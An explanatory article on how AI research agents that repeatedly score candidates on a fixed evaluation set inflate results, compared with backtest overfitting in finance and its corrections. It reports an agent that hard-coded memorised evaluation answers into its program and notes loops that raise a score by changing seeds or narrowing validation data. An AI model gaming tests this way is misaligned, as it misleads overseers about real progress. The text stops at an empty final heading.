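# Research agents that test repeatedly on a fixed evaluation set: overfitting, lessons from financial backtesting, and safeguards

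## How repeated testing inflates the best score

A research agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to a computer, that designs and runs experiments without a person approving each one. In machine learning, such an agent can try hundreds of versions of a program in a few days, score them all on the same data and report the best. The best score reflects luck as well as quality, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that noise has raised. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. It also arises in quantitative finance, where researchers choose trading strategies by simulating them on past prices.

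### One autoresearch loop

The pattern got its name in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founding employees, released a small program for improving a language model overnight. Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives the agent a folder with three files that matter. The file prepare.py downloads the text and contains the scoring code, and the agent may not touch it. The file train.py holds the model and its training procedure, all of it open to change. A page of plain-language instructions, program.md, comes from the human. The agent then repeats one cycle:

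1. It edits train.py, for example by changing the model's depth or the size of its training batches.
2. It trains the model for exactly five minutes.
3. It reads the score, which is the number of bits the model needs per byte of text outside its training data. Lower is better.
4. If the score improved, it keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old version.

At five minutes a cycle, the program runs about 12 experiments an hour and about 100 a night. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that one two-day session ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, ran the program on company data and announced a 19% gain after 37 experiments. Those two numbers alone are not enough to determine how much of the gain was luck.

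A trial is one candidate scored once on the evaluation data, whether or not anyone reports it. A promotion is the decision to replace the current best system with a new candidate. Karpathy's loop promotes a candidate on any improvement. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule, which promotes a candidate only when its score beats the current best by more than a margin ε that allows for noise.

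An autoresearch loop uses up to three datasets. Each candidate learns from the training data. The search repeatedly scores its candidates on a fixed evaluation set, which many papers call the validation set. A sealed test set stays hidden from both the agent and the search until someone uses it to judge the final result. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the one simple trick that machine learning depends on. An autoresearch loop needs a further split because the data that guides the search is no longer a neutral test of what the search finds.

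Karpathy's design, advertised as "One GPU, one file, one metric," has no sealed set. Kim and Park (2026), in *MAGNET*, describe a similar pipeline that uses one evaluation set to analyse errors, select models and decide when to stop, and advise keeping a separate test set for the final report. He et al. go further and separate two kinds of outside data. Every ten iterations, their system compares the agent's progress with an "audit" score that the agent never sees, and undoes recent edits if the two diverge too far. Because the audit score can change the course of the search, they do not count it as sealed, and they judge the final result on "blind" data that no part of the system has read.

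### The best of a hundred equal classifiers

Suppose an agent produces 100 image classifiers, each of which would label 80% of all possible images correctly, and scores them on the same 10,000 images. The standard error of each score, the typical distance between the estimate and the true accuracy, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. If the classifiers make their errors independently, the highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true accuracy (the next section gives the formula). The top-scoring classifier therefore appears to be about 81% accurate, but its expected score on new images is still 80%.

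The extra point is selection bias, also called the winner's curse, which is the amount by which the best of many noisy scores overstates the winner's true quality. Each of the 100 scores is unbiased on its own, but picking the highest introduces the bias.

An autoresearch loop would test the same classifiers one at a time and keep each one that set a new record. In a random order, the second score beats the first with probability 1/2, the third sets a record with probability 1/3, and so on down to 1/100. These probabilities add up to about 4.2, so the agent's log would show about four successive improvements, climbing towards 81%, all of them noise. By the same calculation, 700 changes that made no difference would produce about six "improvements". Karpathy's agent found 20, and they carried over to a larger model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though it may account for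 a few of the 20.

At least one early "improvement" looks like pure luck. In the first results that Karpathy published, the agent had kept a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed is the number that starts the computer's random choices, so changing it does not improve the training method. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes a research loop for a four-legged robot, lists changing seeds and narrowing the validation data among the known ways a loop with a single score can raise it without improving anything. Seeds matter because training is noisy, which adds to the noise from a finite set of test cases. The AI company Prime Intellect found that rerunning the same recipe on the same seed still changes the result slightly, because graphics processors do not compute in a perfectly repeatable way.

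The one-point figure depends on two assumptions, and real searches violate both, with opposite effects on the bias. One is that the candidates' scores are independent. Real candidates are mostly variations on one program and fail on many of the same cases, so they share much of their luck, and shared luck cannot favour one candidate over another. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, the winner's score is half a point too high instead of a full point.

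Many evaluation sets are far smaller than 10,000 cases. Kim and Park's pipeline tried about 5,000 configurations of a video-safety classifier on 592 videos. With that many videos, each of the hundred equal classifiers' scores would have a standard error of 1.6 points, and the best classifier would look about 4 points better than it is. Kim and Park's candidates were more accurate and surely more alike, so their best score must have been inflated much less. But late choices in their search were based on very small differences. The eighth version replaced the seventh with one fewer false negative and two more false positives. Kim and Park checked the final model by holding out one type of video at a time and saw no loss, which is only partly reassuring because the search had already used all 592 videos.

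### Three sources of false improvement

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) separates false promotions by cause: selection within a round, testing over many rounds, and adaptive reuse of the evaluation data.

Selection within a round inflates the best score in the same way as in the example of the hundred classifiers, but on a smaller scale. The agent proposes several candidates, scores them all and promotes the best. Even if the agent received 10,000 new images every round, part of the top candidate's lead in that round would still be due to chance.

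Testing over many rounds creates more chances for error, even when each round uses fresh data. A loop might draw new images each round, compare one candidate with the current system, and promote the candidate whenever it scores higher. If the two are equally good, the candidate wins about half the time, so false promotions are practically certain over 200 rounds.

Adaptive reuse means choosing the next candidate based on earlier scores on the same data. Suppose a new way of cropping images corrects 12 of the 10,000 evaluation cases and spoils 5. The agent keeps it and tries a stronger version. Some of the 7 extra correct answers came from peculiarities of these images, and every later edit that builds on the crop inherits that advantage. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, explains that a score on held-out data is an accurate estimate only if the model does not depend on that data, and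 that the dependence begins once someone modifies a model because of an earlier score. Using fresh images in every round would remove this dependence. The agent could still learn from past scores, but no candidate would be scored on images that had influenced its design.

Hardt illustrates the danger with Freedman's paradox, which takes only two steps. An analyst has records of people's blood pressure and their consumption of hundreds of foods. She first picks the foods that correlate with blood pressure, then fits a model to those foods on the same records and runs a textbook test of fit. The test does not account for the hundreds of variables she discarded after looking at the data, so it can indicate a good fit even when none of the foods is related to blood pressure.

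*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more blatant case. Two coding agents had to write a program that recognises which verses of the Quran appear in an imperfect speech transcript. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its program in each of three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded none. Most of Codex's advantage came from memorised answers to individual evaluation rows. The failure reports had shown the agents the expected answers, but scores alone can also leak answers to an adversary, as a later section explains.

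Older automatic methods also search against a validation score. According to Kahn, critics of autoresearch pointed to AutoML, a family of tools that tune models by random variation or simulated evolution. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments. This makes the search more effective, but it also makes reuse of the validation set highly adaptive, since earlier scores shape later experiments.

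Sun and colleagues measured the combined effect in live loops. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover, and the loop promoted the candidate with the largest gain on 2,000 evaluation cases. Across 30 runs, it made about 390 promotions. On 50,000 separate cases, 75 of these brought no improvement or did harm, though some may be gains too small for even 50,000 cases to detect. The final systems still improved by 7.04 percentage points on average. Their optimism gap, the improvement measured on the fixed evaluation set minus the improvement measured on sealed data, was only 0.43 points. With 10,000 evaluation cases, the gap fell to 0.15 points, but false promotions fell only to 71. A loop can thus accept many worthless changes and still produce a sound overall result, so how serious the problem is depends on whether one cares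 about the individual changes or the final system.

### Counting errors across many tests

The usual protection against promoting a system that was merely lucky is a significance test. It computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable as the observed one if the candidate were no better than the old system. Sun and colleagues use a simple version that ignores cases on which the old and new systems agree. Suppose they disagree on 20 cases and the new system is right on 15 of them. If it were no better, it would have at most a 50% chance of being right on each of these cases, and the probability of it being right on 15 or more would be at most about 0.021. The result therefore passes the customary threshold of 0.05.

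The 5% significance threshold was meant for one test. If an agent runs 100 independent tests on candidates that are no better than the current system, the expected number of false positives is five. The probability of at least one, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The simplest way to limit the chance of a false positive across all the tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 100 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0005, and the new system must win 18 of the 20 cases where the two systems disagree. For the 1,600 possible comparisons in Sun and colleagues' runs (200 rounds of eight candidates), the threshold falls to about 0.00003, and the new system must win 19 of the 20.

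A less strict standard is the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements and all 10 pass at the 0.05 level. Of the other 90, 4.5 will pass on average, so roughly 31% of the accepted changes are false positives. A researcher who can easily retest every accepted change may tolerate that rate, but not one who must guarantee that each change helps.

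In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the Bonferroni rule on 2,000 cases let through no false promotions, but it rejected so many good candidates that the final systems improved by only 2.35 points, a third of what the careless loop achieved. With 10,000 cases, the difference nearly disappeared (6.90 points against 7.19). The correction accounts for the number of tests within and across rounds, even when the tests are correlated, but it assumes that the candidates were designed without the evaluation data. An adaptive loop breaks this assumption because it uses that data to design new candidates.

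### The same procedure on market history

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) give the popular example of holding a stock whenever its average price over the last *m* days exceeds its average over the last *n* days, with *m* smaller than *n*. If both numbers can run from 1 to 50, a computer can score all 1,225 possible pairs on the same price history. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns.

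This search closely resembles an autoresearch loop. Each pair of numbers is a trial, the price history is the fixed evaluation set, and choosing the pair with the highest Sharpe ratio risks the same selection bias as choosing the best of a hundred classifiers. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) uses the term "backtest overfitting" for trying many variations of a strategy on one dataset.

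Unseen data is harder to find in finance than in machine learning. A laboratory can often collect more images, but a market has only one past, and most researchers have already seen it. Bailey and colleagues single out two analysts, Leinweber and Sisk, who announced a strategy at a conference and promised to publish, six months later, its results on prices from after the announcement.

There are four competing views of the problem. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can judge a best score without knowing how many trials produced it, so every result should be corrected for that number. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) found little substantial overfitting in more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, which suggests that reuse is mostly harmless in practice. Others place more blame on what an agent can see or alter, and on what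 its report leaves out, than on the number of trials. Hardt, like Sun and colleagues, would let the search continue but limit what the evaluation reveals to it.

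## The case from finance: correct every result for the number of trials

Bailey and colleagues compare an unreported search for a trading strategy with an old email fraud. Suppose a fund manager emails a stock market forecast to 102,400 people, telling half that prices will rise next month and half that they will fall. After the month, the manager drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and repeats the process with the rest. After ten months, 100 people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row, and some may be ready to hand over their savings. They cannot detect the fraud by studying those ten forecasts, because the evidence is in the emails that other people received.

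A backtest can mislead in the same way. Over five years, a strategy with no skill has about a 1.3% chance of showing an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 or more, so that result is fairly good evidence of skill if the researcher tested only one strategy. But if she tested 45 independent strategies and reported the best, luck alone would produce a Sharpe ratio of about 1 on average. The reported backtest would look the same in both cases. Bailey and colleagues conclude that it is "impossible to assess the risk of overfitting" without the number of trials, which they observe financial researchers almost never report.

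The case for correction holds even when analysts are honest and their strategies are simple. Bailey and colleagues think that most analysts sincerely believe their backtests, and they point out that large fund companies routinely close their worst funds and open new ones, which hides failures whatever the motive. A trading rule with seven on-off settings has 128 versions, and if these are independent and worthless, the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio above 2.6 on one year of data.

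### The expected best of N worthless strategies

To correct for the number of trials, one has to know how good the best of N worthless strategies should look. Assume that every true Sharpe ratio is zero and that the measured ones scatter independently around zero in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For large N, the expected value of the highest is approximately

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

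Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.5772.

The formula comes from extreme value theory. The highest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The curve peaks near Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), the level that one draw in N exceeds on average. Its width is the distance from the peak to Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne)), and its mean lies γ ≈ 0.577 widths above the peak. For 100 trials, the peak is at 2.33 and the width is 0.35, so the mean is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35 = 2.53. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post that implements the method, reports an average of 2.50 from 10,000 simulated searches of 100 trials each.

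Real scores rarely have a standard deviation of 1, so the expected best is K(N) multiplied by the standard deviation of the trial scores. For the hundred image classifiers in the previous section, the standard deviation was 0.4 percentage points, which is why the best of them looked about one point too good.

K(N) has no upper limit, but it grows slowly. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises it from 2.53 to 3.26, and a million trials raise it only to 4.87. A rough count of trials is therefore enough for a useful correction. For example, an investor who knows only that a researcher ran "several hundred" backtests can set a sensible hurdle.

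### How long a backtest must be

The same formula can be used to calculate how much data a backtest needs, called the minimum backtest length. Suppose a worthless strategy has T returns, q of them per year. The average return has a standard error of σ/√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the returns. Dividing by σ gives the standard error of the Sharpe ratio per period, 1/√T, and multiplying by √q annualizes it. The result is √(q/T), or 1/√y for a backtest of y years. This error depends only on the number of years, so switching from weekly to daily prices doesn't reduce it.

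The expected best annual Sharpe ratio among N worthless strategies is then K(N)/√y. Setting this equal to a target S and solving for y gives

minimum backtest length = (K(N)/S)² years

For 45 trials, K(N) is 2.236, the square root of 5 to three decimal places, so with five years of data the expected best is 1.

| Independent worthless trials | K(N) | Years of data at which the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is 1 |
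|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 23.7 |

Bailey and colleagues find that the best of 45 worthless strategies tested on five years of data will show a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average. The best result varies, so the chance that at least one strategy reaches 1 is about 44%, and it takes about 235 trials to raise that chance to 95%. They therefore overstate their result when they warn that a researcher who tries more than 45 configurations is "almost guaranteed" to find a worthless strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1. They are more careful when they call the minimum backtest length necessary but not sufficient for avoiding overfitting.

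The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,225 pairs of moving averages in the previous section were independent, they would require 11 years of data. But neighbouring pairs produce nearly the same trades, so they actually require much less. Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the number of independent trials with principal component analysis, which finds how many separate patterns account for most of the variation in a set of returns.

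A strategy chosen because it got lucky in a backtest may lose money on new data. In one simulation, Bailey and colleagues generated random price paths, picked the best strategy on the first half of the data and followed it through the second. The winners' Sharpe ratios averaged about 1.7 in the first half and zero in the second. They then forced every path to have the same average return over the whole period. A path that did well in the first half now had to do badly in the second, so the winners lost money. The winners also lost money when prices tended to drift back towards a long-run level. Bailey and colleagues argue that a good backtest predicts losses if nobody has controlled for overfitting. This conclusion holds only if real markets reverse themselves in this way, which a simulation cannot establish.

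### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The minimum backtest length depends only on the number of trials and the target. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use more information about the search and its winner. Their measure is a confidence level between 0 and 1, and its usual description is the probability that a strategy's true Sharpe ratio exceeds zero after allowing for the search:

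DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The other terms are as follows:

- SR is the winner's measured Sharpe ratio per period, for example per day.
- SR₀ is the expected best of N worthless trials. It equals K(N) × √V, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all trials.
- T is the number of returns in the backtest. A longer record makes the same lead over SR₀ more convincing.
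- skew is the skewness of the winner's returns. It is negative if large losses are more common than large gains.
- kurt is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

Without SR₀, this is the older probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which tests a single strategy against a benchmark the investor chooses. López de Prado (2017) shows in *The Sharp Razor* why the last two terms matter. A fund has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.59 over two years of monthly returns, which have a skewness of about −2.4 and a kurtosis of about 10. If the returns were normal, an investor could be 98% confident that the fund's true Sharpe ratio was above zero. With the actual returns, that confidence falls to 91%, and the fund needs a third year at the same level to reach 95%. A strategy that earns small, steady profits and occasionally suffers a large loss can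 have a high Sharpe ratio until the loss occurs, so its past Sharpe ratio is less reliable.

*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* works through a strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5, the best of 100 trials whose annual Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5. The backtest covers 1,250 trading days, and the returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. With 252 trading days to a year, the calculation has four steps:

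1. The daily Sharpe ratio is 2.5/√252 = 0.1575.
2. The benchmark is √(0.5/252) × 2.53 = 0.1127 per day, or 1.79 per year.
3. The correction for skewness and kurtosis is √(1 + 3 × 0.1575 + 2.25 × 0.1575²) = 1.236.
4. The winner's lead, in standard errors, is (0.1575 − 0.1127) × √1249 / 1.236 = 1.28, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

The strategy therefore narrowly fails the customary 95% test. Most of the doubt comes from the number of trials. If the researcher had tried only this strategy, the benchmark would be zero and the result would exceed 0.9999. With 45 trials, the result would be 0.95. With all 100 trials but normal returns instead of skewed ones, it would rise only to 0.94.

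The 0.90 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.79 would show 2.5 or more about 10% of the time. The blog post interprets it as a 10% chance that the strategy does not earn money at all, but calculating that chance would also require knowing how often strategies of this type work.

The 100 trials had a variance of 0.5, but over 1,250 days luck alone would give worthless strategies a variance of only about 0.2, so some of the trials must really have been better than others. The deflated Sharpe ratio does not separate those real differences from noise. With a variance of 0.2, the benchmark would fall from 1.79 to 1.14 and the result would rise from 0.90 to 0.99. Trying many plainly bad ideas therefore raises the benchmark higher than luck justifies, and the result for the best strategy can depend as much on the spread of the trials as on their number.

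### Haircuts and the t > 3 hurdle

Many investors allow for overfitting by cutting every backtested Sharpe ratio in half. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, replace this rule of thumb with a calculated "haircut". They convert the Sharpe ratio into a p-value, adjust it for the number of tests, and convert the result back to a Sharpe ratio. The conversion uses the t-ratio (the average return divided by its standard error), which equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years.

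In their example, a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years of monthly returns. Its t-ratio is 0.75 × √20 = 3.35, and the p-value for a single test is 0.0008. If the researcher ran 200 independent tests, the probability that at least one worthless strategy would do as well is 1 − (1 − 0.0008)²⁰⁰, or about 0.15. In a single test, a p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.32, so correcting for the 200 tests lowers the strategy's Sharpe ratio by almost 60%.

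The correction is proportionally smaller for strategies with higher Sharpe ratios. Assuming 50 trials, Harvey and Liu cut a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 by almost half for a well-known strategy that buys shares that are cheap relative to earnings. Another strategy, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, loses 7.9%. They conclude that halving the Sharpe ratio is too lenient below about 0.4 and too harsh above 1. The length of the record also matters. Their software cuts a Sharpe ratio of 0.91 by 52% when the record covers only ten years and the researcher ran 100 tests.

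The 0.75 example assumes independent tests. For correlated ones, Harvey and Liu compare the Bonferroni correction with two less severe methods. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method, or BHY, limits the false discovery rate and is valid for any dependence between the tests. Suppose six strategies have p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. At the 5% level, five pass without correction, one under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under BHY. Harvey and Liu recommend BHY because investors can tolerate a few false discoveries. Even under BHY, with 300 tests, 20 years of data and annual volatility of 10%, a strategy must earn 7.4% a year to pass, compared with 4.4% in a single test.

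All these adjustments require knowing how many tests were run, but researchers rarely publish their failures. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, address this problem for the whole field of "factors", characteristics such as a company's size that might explain why some shares earn more than others, of which academics had documented at least 316. They fitted a statistical model in which some factors are worthless, weak results often go unpublished, and returns are correlated. They then used the model to estimate the total number of tests from the published t-ratios. They conclude that a new factor needs a t-ratio above 3.0, rather than the usual 2.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are probably false. For a strategy with a 20-year record, the higher threshold raises the required Sharpe ratio from 0.45 to 0.67.

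A t-ratio hurdle of 3 is milder than a Bonferroni correction for 316 tests, which would require about 3.8. Its advantage is that researchers do not have to disclose how many tests they ran, but this also means the hurdle is the same for someone who tested one idea from economic theory and someone who let a computer try thousands. The best of about 420 independent, worthless strategies has an expected t-ratio of 3. If the 700 experiments in the autoresearch session described earlier had been independent and worthless, their expected best would have been 3.15. A fixed hurdle set for human researchers is therefore too low for a single long automated search.

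### The probability of backtest overfitting

A different approach dispenses with formulas for the best of N and uses the complete return history of every trial. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2015), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, ask how often the strategy that wins on one half of the data turns out to be below average on the other half. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Arrange the returns in a table with one row per day and one column per trial.
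2. Cut the table into an even number of equal blocks of consecutive days, for example 16.
3. Choose eight blocks as the in-sample half and leave the other eight as the out-of-sample half. There are 12,870 ways to do this (the paper prints 12,780).
4. For each split, find the trial with the highest in-sample Sharpe ratio and look up its out-of-sample rank among all the trials.
5. Count the splits in which the winner ranks below the out-of-sample median. Their share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

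With four blocks, A to D, there are six splits. The winner on A and B is tested on C and D, the winner on C and D is tested on A and B, and so on. If there are 99 trials and the winner on A and B beats only 19 of the other 98 on C and D, it ranks well below the median, so this split counts as overfitting. Each block is used for selection as often as for testing, and the blocks keep neighbouring days together. With four years of daily data, each of 16 blocks covers a quarter of a year.

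If all the trials are pure noise, the winner on one half of the data is no more likely than any other trial to do well on the other half, so the expected probability of backtest overfitting is about 50%. Bailey and colleagues tested this on a random series of 1,000 daily prices. They searched through 8,800 monthly trading rules, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and whether to bet on rising or falling prices. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero. However, the probability of backtest overfitting was 55%. They then added a real pattern to a new random series by raising the returns on the first five trading days of each month. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.54, only slightly higher, but the probability of backtest overfitting fell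 to 13%.

The algorithm thus separated two backtests that looked much alike. But the same example raises doubts about the cut-off. Bailey and colleagues suggest it would be customary to reject anything above 5%, but doing so would also reject the rule that had found a real effect.

The measure assesses the selection process rather than the selected strategy. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner on one half will often rank below the median on the other, so the probability will be high even if every candidate makes money. It can be close to zero when every candidate loses money but one consistently loses least. Bailey and colleagues therefore also report how often the winner loses money out of sample, which was 53% of splits for the random series and 13% for the series with the real pattern.

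Leaving out failed trials makes overfitting look less likely. Adding trials that are certain to fail also biases the result, because any serious candidate will rank above them. Bailey and colleagues would include only the final outcome of each guided search, in which earlier results determine what to try next. An autoresearch loop is a guided search, so by this rule a run of 700 experiments would supply a single column, and the algorithm would have nothing to rank it against. Bailey and colleagues also warn against choosing strategies by their probability of backtest overfitting, because the search would then overfit that measure too.

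### The bootstrap alternative

In 2000, the econometrician Halbert White published the Reality Check, another method that uses complete return histories. It tests whether the best of many strategies beats a benchmark, such as buying and holding, by more than luck would explain. For each day and each trading signal, the method subtracts the benchmark's logarithmic return from the signal's (Donoho 2020, lecture slides).

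A bootstrap then creates artificial histories by drawing stretches of days at random, with repeats, from the real one. Every strategy gets the same days. The test subtracts each strategy's actual average advantage from its artificial results, so that none has a real edge, and records the best result in each history. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the best strategy does at least as well as the real winner did.

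Because all the strategies share the same resampled days, the resampling preserves any correlation between them. If two moving-average rules are nearly identical, their returns rise and fall together in every artificial history, so the second rule adds almost nothing to the expected best result. There is therefore no need to estimate the number of independent trials.

In the original test, a large number of hopeless strategies can make a good one harder to detect, because the test assumes that even the hopeless ones are as good as the benchmark. Peter Hansen's 2005 refinement measures each strategy's advantage relative to its own variability and largely removes the influence of clearly bad strategies. This makes it harder to hide or discredit a good result by padding the list of trials.

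### What each correction requires

The methods differ mainly in how much of the trial ledger they use and in what they do about similar trials.

| Method | Record needed | Dependence between trials |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | Number of trials | Assumes independence; asks for too many years if trials are similar |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Number of trials, variance of their Sharpe ratios, and the winner's returns | Needs the effective number of trials, estimated separately |
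| Haircut, simple version | Number of tests and the winner's Sharpe ratio | Assumes independence |
| Haircut, model-based version | Assumed number of tests and average correlation | Allows for correlation, if the assumed level is right |
| t > 3 hurdle | None from the individual researcher | Relies on a model of the whole field |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Returns of every trial on the same dates | Allows any correlation between trials; less suitable if returns depend strongly on earlier ones |
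| Reality Check and Hansen's refinement | Returns of every trial and of a benchmark on the same dates | Allows any correlation between trials; assumes stable behaviour over time |

Unreported trials are a problem for all of these corrections. A researcher who ran 1,000 backtests but reported only 100 would face a benchmark of 2.53 standard deviations instead of 3.26. Treating correlated trials as independent causes the opposite error and sets the benchmark too high. In the random-price example, the best of 8,800 rules had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over four years, about what one would expect from the best of 100 independent trials. Applying the formula to all 8,800 would have set the benchmark at 1.9.

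None of the methods can fix a faulty simulation. If a backtest ignores trading costs or uses prices that were not yet available on the day of the trade, every trial shares the error, and correcting for luck does not remove it.

### Held-out data as a substitute

Bailey and colleagues argue that researchers running backtests can't avoid these calculations by setting some data aside and testing the winner on it, partly because, as noted earlier, most researchers have already seen the market's past. They also cite advice against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, or about 20 years for a strategy that trades weekly. And setting aside the most recent years removes the data likely to resemble the future most closely.

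They also object that a held-out test ignores the number of trials. That number matters only if the held-out data was not really unseen or if the researcher uses it more than once. If she picks one strategy and tests it once on data that played no part in the search, it makes no difference whether she tried ten others or ten thousand, because the winner's luck on the old data does not carry over to the new.

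Harvey and Liu add that such reuse is hard for outsiders to detect. In this case, outsiders don't know how many times the researcher opened the held-out data.

Harvey and Liu accept that a test on truly new data judges a strategy more cleanly, but say that for most trading strategies no such data exists when an investor has to decide. Splitting the existing data weakens either the search or the final test. If 1,000 observations are divided equally, a good strategy may do poorly by chance on the first 500 and never reach the second stage. If the researcher uses 900 for the search, the remaining 100 are too few to tell good strategies from bad. Harvey and Liu tentatively propose that a strategy should first have to pass a lenient test on one part of the data, with a p-value threshold of 0.2, and then a test on the held-out part. It would also have to pass a test on the full history, corrected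 for every strategy tried.

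## How far selected trading strategies fall on new data

A few years after a researcher chooses a strategy, anyone who knows the date of the choice can compare the strategy's Sharpe ratio before and after it. The later prices are the truly new data that Harvey and Liu complain an investor lacks when deciding.

Selection bias is only one possible reason a strategy does worse on new data. Other traders may copy the strategy and compete away its profits, the backtest may have left out trading costs, or the market may have changed. These causes produce different patterns. A fall caused by selection bias should be larger when there were more trials and should appear as soon as the new data begins, whereas copying can start only once other people know about the strategy.

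### More backtests, bigger disappointments

Quantopian was a website where the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of results on data its author had not used. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

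Noise in the later results partly explains why backtested Sharpe ratios predicted them poorly. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4 (1/√0.5), so even the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios would have been poor predictors. But a machine-learning model that used many features of the backtests, such as volatility and the largest loss, explained 17% of the variation in later results among algorithms it had not seen. Some of the later performance was predictable, but the backtested Sharpe ratio captured little of it.

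Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests an algorithm's author had run, the further its performance on new data fell short of its backtest. This is the most direct evidence that the number of trials matters. Copying is an unlikely explanation because the code was private, and a change in the market should have hurt lightly tested algorithms too. But elaborate algorithms may need more test runs and may also break more easily when conditions change, which could explain the link.

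### Strategies sold by banks

Investment banks sell "alternative beta" strategies, which follow fixed rules to earn returns from sources other than a general rise in share prices. One example is holding currencies that pay high interest. A bank publishes a backtest when it launches such a strategy and typically cannot change the rules afterwards, so the launch date cleanly separates simulated results from live ones.

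*Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2017) examines 215 trading strategies selected from a database of about 3,000. The backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. According to a summary by the investment firm Alpha Architect (2016), the median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live operation. The median strategy lost 73% of its Sharpe ratio, and the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more than the simplest.

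With 10.7 years of data, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 0.31, so the fall of 0.89 is about 2.9 standard errors. By the formula for the expected best of N trials, a bank would have had to pick its typical product from about 300 independent variants of equal quality for selection alone to explain a fall that large, and from far more if the variants resembled each other. Other causes therefore probably contributed. The effect of complexity is consistent with selection, since a complex rule has more settings to tune, but complex strategies may also cost more to run.

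*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Chang Liu, 2026) attributes most of the fall in returns after launch to launch timing. Liu works for an asset manager, which supplied data on 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. He scaled every strategy to a volatility of 10% a year and compared its returns in the six or twelve months before launch with those in the same period after it. Returns fell by 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points, or 0.2 to 0.3 in Sharpe ratio. When he measured each strategy against the average of similar ones, such as a momentum strategy against other momentum strategies, backtested returns barely predicted live returns. Strategies launched after an unusually good period for their category fell by over four percentage points more than those launched after an unusually bad one. All returns are before trading costs, so those costs cannot explain the results.

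Liu's method is better at detecting good timing than overfitting. When a bank tunes a rule on 14 years of data, the resulting luck is spread over all 14 years, so only a small part of it falls in the last six or twelve months. Choosing when to launch is also a form of selection, because luck shared by all momentum strategies can make one launch date look better than another. Correcting for the number of variants does not remove this bias, since the shared luck does not favour any one variant.

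### Before and after publication

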